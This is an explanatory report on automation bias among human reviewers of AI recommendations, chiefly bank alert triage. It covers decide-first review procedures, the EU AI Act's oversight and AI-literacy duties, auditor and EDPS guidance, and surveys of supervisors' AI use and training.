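A system can label doubtful advice instead of hiding it. Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The benchmark figure was meant to set general expectations, and the traffic light was meant to direct attention to the doubtful cases.

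The combination raised scores by 7.6 percentage points, about half the 14-point gap between physicians given sound advice and those given flawed advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. However, the two trials made different comparisons.

The physicians may have improved without learning to judge the advice. The light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it gave the physicians a second machine opinion on each case. Someone who distrusted every red light could have scored higher without reading the cases more closely. To test whether the light teaches judgment, researchers could remove it after a period of use and see whether people still catch the errors. They could also include cases in which the light is wrong.

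A second automated check can still be useful. Suppose it shows a red light for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. It would mark 80 of the 765 recommended closures, including four of the five suspicious alerts. Reviewing those 80 would take about 27 hours, or less than seven hours per suspicious alert, compared with 51 hours per suspicious alert if reviewers checked every recommended closure.

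In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of red lights from the same system would mark a real error, compared with 5% in the bank's queue. The bank's reviewers might therefore start to ignore red lights. They might also stop reading alerts with a green light, including the fifth suspicious one. The models behind the light can miss the same errors as the model they are rating, so a bank has to measure these rates on its own cases.

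### Methods for a group

Some decisions go to a committee, such as whether to approve a new monitoring model or whether a bank's controls are adequate. For these decisions, Jansen and Aelen, in their study for the Dutch central bank, suggest methods that make a group consider alternatives to its favoured answer.

Comparing competing hypotheses is meant to counter confirmation bias. The group lists every plausible explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. If a monitoring system suddenly produces fewer alerts, customers may have changed their behaviour, the bank may have raised a threshold, or a data feed may have failed. The fall in alerts fits all three explanations, so it does not help the group choose between them. A count of the transactions that reached the system would distinguish a failed feed from the other two.

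The closest experimental support is the auditor training by Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman, which used similar steps, but those auditors worked individually.

Organised dissent gives one member the job of arguing against the conclusion the group prefers. It can bring out objections that people would otherwise keep to themselves, particularly when a senior colleague has already spoken. The role should rotate, because colleagues may learn to discount a permanent critic. They may also discount an objection if they know the speaker doesn't believe it.

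In the third method, members imagine that a year has passed and the decision has turned out badly, then each write down what went wrong. This helps counter overconfidence and planning for a single outcome. A committee about to approve a sanctions filter might imagine a regulator's fine and realise that nobody has compared the software's list with the official one.

Jansen and Aelen did not test dissent or imagined failure, so their study does not show how many errors either method would prevent at a bank. A half-hour meeting of four people takes two hours of staff time, enough to review six alerts, so these methods suit decisions that affect thousands of cases. Members should write down their views before the discussion, for the same reason that a reviewer should decide before seeing the model's answer.

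### One alert, decided first

In a hypothetical example of decide-first review, a café's account receives £38,000 in a month from a building firm, far more than usual, and a transaction-volume rule triggers an alert. The reviewer can see which rule fired, the transactions and the customer's file. A second model has already stored its recommendation, but the software hides it until the reviewer decides.

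| Step | What the record contains | Entry for this alert |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Possible explanations, and the evidence that would separate them | Staff catering, a private loan or a false invoice. Check the invoice against the size of the firm's workforce |
| Decide | Provisional decision, probability that the case is suspicious, main evidence | Escalate, 30%. At £8 a meal, the invoice covers about four meals per worker per working day |
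| See the recommendation | The model's stored advice and reason | Close. The building firm has been a customer for years without an alert |
| Check the reason | Whether it is true, and whether it answers the main evidence | True, but it does not explain the number of meals |
| Decide again | Final decision, probability, and the reason for any change | Escalate, 5%. The model's record lowers the probability, but the invoice remains unexplained |

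In the invented queue, the model recommends closing 10% of suspicious alerts and 80% of harmless ones. A recommendation to close should therefore divide the odds of suspicion by eight, which lowers the probability from 30% to 5%. That is still above the 3% at which escalation is worthwhile. The probability should fall by less if the model used the same evidence as the reviewer.

Suppose instead that the reviewer had closed the alert and the invoice later proved false. An ordinary file would show only a wrong closure that agreed with the model. The decide-first record would show whether the reviewer had overlooked the number of meals, or had noticed it and then deferred to the model. In the first case, the reviewer needs practice in reading invoices. In the second, the supervisor should discuss with the reviewer how much weight the model's advice deserves.

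Patterns appear once there are more records. Suppose a team reviews 200 randomly chosen alerts this way, and its provisional decisions differ from the model's on 40. Experienced colleagues re-examine those 40 without seeing either decision, and conclude that the model was right on 28 and the reviewer on 12. If reviewers switched to the model's answer on 27 of the 28 and on nine of the 12, the advice produced a net gain of 18 correct decisions. But reviewers kept their own answer in only three of the 12 cases where they had been right, so their relative self-reliance is 25%.

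The re-examination takes about 13 hours. It will not reveal mistakes that both the reviewer and the model made, so the colleagues should also look at some alerts on which the two agreed. The colleagues can be wrong too, and planted cases provide a check on their conclusions.

Reviewers under pressure may enter a token first decision and wait for the model's output. This is fairly easy to spot in the record, because the entries will be quick, cite no particular document and nearly always change when the model's output differs. The supervisor should find out whether the queue leaves enough time for the procedure before blaming the reviewer.

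The same screen can hide the analyst's conclusion until the supervisor who signs off the file has recorded a separate decision, so that both assess the evidence independently. Because this requires a second full review, a bank could reserve it for a random sample and for cases in which the analyst changed a decision to match the model.

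## What regulators ask for and what training is given

A bank that hides the model's recommendation until the reviewer has decided is probably doing more than the law requires. The article of the European Union's AI Act that mentions automation bias does not seem to cover most systems used to detect fraud or money laundering. A separate duty to teach staff about AI covers them, but the EU weakened that duty in July 2026.

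### Article 14 and automation bias

The Act places its strictest rules on "high-risk" systems and divides responsibilities between providers and deployers. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses the system. A bank that buys a monitoring model is therefore a deployer, and a bank that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer. A supervisory authority that uses AI is also a deployer, because the definition includes public bodies.

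Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

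Article 26 requires a bank that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both articles without changing their wording. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027. A system already on the market or in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore keep using an older high-risk system for years without either article applying to it.

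### Whether fraud and money-laundering systems are high-risk

Annex III, as adopted by the European Union (2024), includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit this exception to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud. A tool that spots forged bank statements in loan applications would qualify, even if the lender later used its output in a credit assessment.

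The Commission does not regard systems for detecting money laundering as related to financial fraud, so the exception does not cover them. They still fall outside the credit category unless they are also meant to assess creditworthiness.

| System | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Detects forged documents in loan applications | Not high-risk if fraud detection is its main purpose |
| Monitors transactions for money laundering | Outside the credit category |
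| Looks for money laundering and also assesses individuals' creditworthiness | May be high-risk |
| Sets individuals' credit scores for loans | High-risk |
| Prices life insurance and also flags possible fraud | High-risk. If the fraud feature is a separate system, only that feature falls outside the category |

The draft guidelines classify a system as high-risk based on what it is for, so a provider cannot take it out of that category simply by adding a human reviewer. The guidelines treat human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

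The Act also has a law enforcement category. Under the draft guidelines, rules for public authorities extend to private firms that do outsourced work for them, so a bank that ran a detection system on behalf of the police would need to check that category separately.

An AI tool that a bank uses to rate its reviewers on their handling of planted cases could also be high-risk, because Annex III lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A spreadsheet that counts hits and false alarms would probably not be covered, because the Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer how to produce an output.

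All of this could change. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the guidelines as a non-binding draft of 19 May 2026 with no formal timetable for adoption. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. For now, a bank has good reason to think that Article 14 does not apply to ordinary transaction monitoring, but it should record its reasons.

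### The weaker duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems at every level of risk, so it covers a bank's model for detecting money laundering. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 it has required them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

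The European Union says it made the change because strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. That is a reasonable concern, since a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements hardly needs the same training as a bank. But the new wording mainly lets a regulator ask what a bank did to teach its reviewers, whereas the old wording let it ask whether they knew enough.

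The measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they will use the system and the people it will affect. A general course on writing prompts would therefore be a poor fit for reviewers who check a model's recommendations to close alerts. But Article 4 does not mention automation bias or require employers to test whether training improves decisions.

Some automated controls may fall outside even this duty. A filter that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 follows a fixed rule that a person wrote, so it probably does not meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer. Its reviewers can still trust it too much, but a bank that planned its training around that definition would leave them out.

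### Why a duty of awareness may achieve little

A provider might try to satisfy the awareness part of Article 14 with a warning about automation bias in the manual or on the screen. Neither training nor on-screen prompts measurably reduced the professional pilots' errors. A regulator would also learn little about reviewers' decisions by asking whether they know about the bias.

This objection is weaker against Articles 14 and 26 taken together, because they also require that overseers be able to overrule the system and that the deployer give them the training and authority to do so. An examiner can look for these conditions in a bank's procedures.

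Responsibility is harder to divide, because the vendor designs the screen while the bank decides how many alerts each reviewer gets and what earns a bonus. Suppose the vendor's manual warns about over-reliance, but the bank's targets leave ten minutes for each alert, and a reviewer closes one that should have been escalated. The vendor can point to its warning and the bank to its training records, leaving the reviewer to take the blame.

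Article 14 lets a provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, so a vendor could set a minimum review time in its instructions. But vendors selling a time-saving product have little reason to do so.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear. The EDPS is discussing regulation in general and does not interpret the Act.

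A bank can settle part of the question in its contract, which could require the vendor to supply error rates and examples of known failures. The bank would then measure how its reviewers respond to them. Under the Omnibus, a similar duty would apply if a bank turned a model it had bought to detect money laundering into a credit-scoring system. The original provider would have to tell the bank about the model's known limitations and ways it fails, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a change. A bank that uses the model as sold would find that information just as useful when planning a course.

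### What auditors' own standards say

Auditors have professional guidance on automation bias whether or not the AI Act covers their work. ISA 220 (Revised), the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. It suggests alerting the audit team to situations in which bias is more likely.

The international ethics code for professional accountants also lists automation bias. It suggests training in identifying bias, along with consulting experts and colleagues. The code covers accountants in business as well as auditors, so it can apply to an accountant who supervises compliance in a bank.

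Both texts make these suggestions in explanatory material, which helps accountants apply the requirements but is not a requirement. Auditors must exercise professional scepticism, but a firm can choose how to deal with automation bias. A firm that ran an annual lecture would be following the code's suggestion about training, even if the lecture did not change how its staff treated a tool's output.

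### What the EDPS asks of employers

The EDPS paper is much more specific than the Act about what people need to oversee a system. It covers automated decisions in general, including those made by fixed rules, so it also applies to controls that don't use AI. The table lists the training topics the paper recommends, with a banking example of each.

| Training topic | Illustration for a bank |
|---|---|
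| How the system works and where its limits are | Which data the model uses, and how often it is wrong in this queue |
| Examples of failures, and how to respond | Closed alerts that later proved suspicious |
| What the operator has to do | When to escalate, and whether to decide before seeing the recommendation |
| Tools for correcting the system | How to reopen an alert or report a faulty rule |
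| The purpose of the review | How much harm a missed case does compared with a needless escalation |
| Criteria for cases with no clear right answer | What the bank treats as reasonable suspicion |
| Differences in experience | Separate material for new reviewers and for examiners |

The list is sensible, but the evidence for the second topic is narrower than the EDPS suggests. The EDPS cites the 2008 spacecraft experiment, in which practice on missed alarms did not help trainees reject a wrong diagnosis. An employer could follow the recommendation by training reviewers on only one kind of failure and leave them unprepared for the others.

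The paper also asks employers to give reviewers enough time, and says the amount depends on the decision. Checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The paper does not set a number of minutes, but a bank can work out what its staffing allows. If ten reviewers together have 300 productive hours and receive 1,800 alerts a week, they have an average of ten minutes per alert, regardless of the time set in the written procedure.

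Working conditions matter too. The *TechDispatch* calls for stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, and says that operators must be able to overrule the system without fearing consequences from their employer. Two of its examples involve staff who handled individual cases, as compliance reviewers do:

- In Poland, an algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted unemployed people into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.
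- In Australia, the Robodebt system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume.

More training might have helped the Polish advisers, but not those whose managers forbade changes. A course on automation bias would not have solved the problem in the Australian case, because employees had the power to overrule the system and, according to the EDPS, understood enough to do so.

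The paper also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. The professionals showed no tendency to prefer the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests first. If reviewers do the same, they will probably put clearing the queue ahead of challenging the model when that is what their bank praises, even if it tells them to challenge the model.

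The EDPS recommends regular external audits to check whether oversight works. These would examine how far operators depend on the system, whether they see its output before forming a view, and whether their training encourages critical thinking. It gives the example of an audit in Spain that found police officers followed a domestic violence risk tool's assessment in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool. As in the invented queue, an auditor cannot tell good judgment from copying by the agreement rate alone, and would also need cases with known answers.

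The recommendations do not bind banks. The EDPS supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, and its paper discusses good practice, drawing on experiments, audits and press reports of varying quality. A bank could still use it as a checklist for the working conditions that courses on bias tend to leave out.

### The 12% figure

Supervisory authorities are themselves using more AI. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) reports that more than 75% of authorities use it for supervision, up from 24.2% the year before. The current share works out to slightly less, since 25.7% of the 35 authorities that answered, or nine, reported no use, leaving 26 (74.3%) that used AI. The previous edition surveyed 33 authorities, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*, so 24.2% would have been eight.

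A rise from eight to 26 is too large to dismiss as chance, although authorities interested in AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. The most common use, summarising documents, can lead to omission errors, though it may sound less risky than scoring banks or alerts. An examiner who reads only the summary can miss a failed control test that the summary left out.

Other surveys suggest much of this use is at an early stage. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* describes a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 130 regulators, in which 40% were still exploring AI and only 2% had reached the most advanced stage. Among financial firms, 40% were in one of the two most advanced stages. Examiners may therefore have less experience with AI than the bank staff whose use of it they assess.

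Figures on training are scarcer and easier to misread. *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion article by Resch in American Banker, cites the State of SupTech Report 2025 as finding that only 12% of financial authorities require training on "ethical AI principles for developers and users". A course on ethical principles might mention automation bias along with privacy and fairness, but it is not training in cognitive bias.

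The 12% could therefore overstate or understate how common cognitive bias training is. It would include an authority whose compulsory course covered only discrimination by models, but exclude one that taught examiners about automation bias in their general training or offered a good optional course.

The 12% and 74% figures come from different surveys, and the authorities that require training may not all use AI, so subtracting one from the other does not show that 62% of authorities use AI without training their staff. Resch also reports that 67% of authorities are "deploying, piloting or exploring" AI, which is a much looser definition than use.

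In the same report, only 8.1% of authorities named algorithmic bias or discrimination as a barrier to using AI. Resch finds this alarmingly low and suggests that authorities without bias audits may not see the problem. Authorities may also miss errors by examiners, since an authority that never tests how its staff respond to wrong output cannot know how often they accept it.

### Courses without results

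The Cambridge SupTech Lab offers financial authorities online programmes on the skills needed for digital transformation. Resch wants such training to teach supervisors to question AI tools as well as use them, which is closer to what a reviewer of red flags needs.

Skillcast, a company that sells compliance training, surveyed more than 100 people in the UK who work in compliance, learning or training (The Global Recruiter, 2026). Almost 70% said that senior managers actively promoted compliance, compared with fewer than half in 2025, but many organisations had limited evidence that their training made a difference. Although Skillcast has a commercial interest in finding gaps that its products might fill, this last finding is plausible because most employers can count who finished a course far more easily than they can measure what those people do afterwards.

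None of these surveys or programme descriptions measures whether trained staff make better decisions about alerts, and no published evaluation of a bias course for compliance reviewers appears to measure this either. The closest evidence is still Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman's study of auditor training, which did not involve AI advice.

A bank can therefore report that 98% of its reviewers completed a course without knowing whether they now follow fewer wrong recommendations. An examiner could ask for the reviewers' hit and false alarm rates on planted cases before and after the course. If the bank had never measured them, the examiner would learn that the completion rate was its only result.
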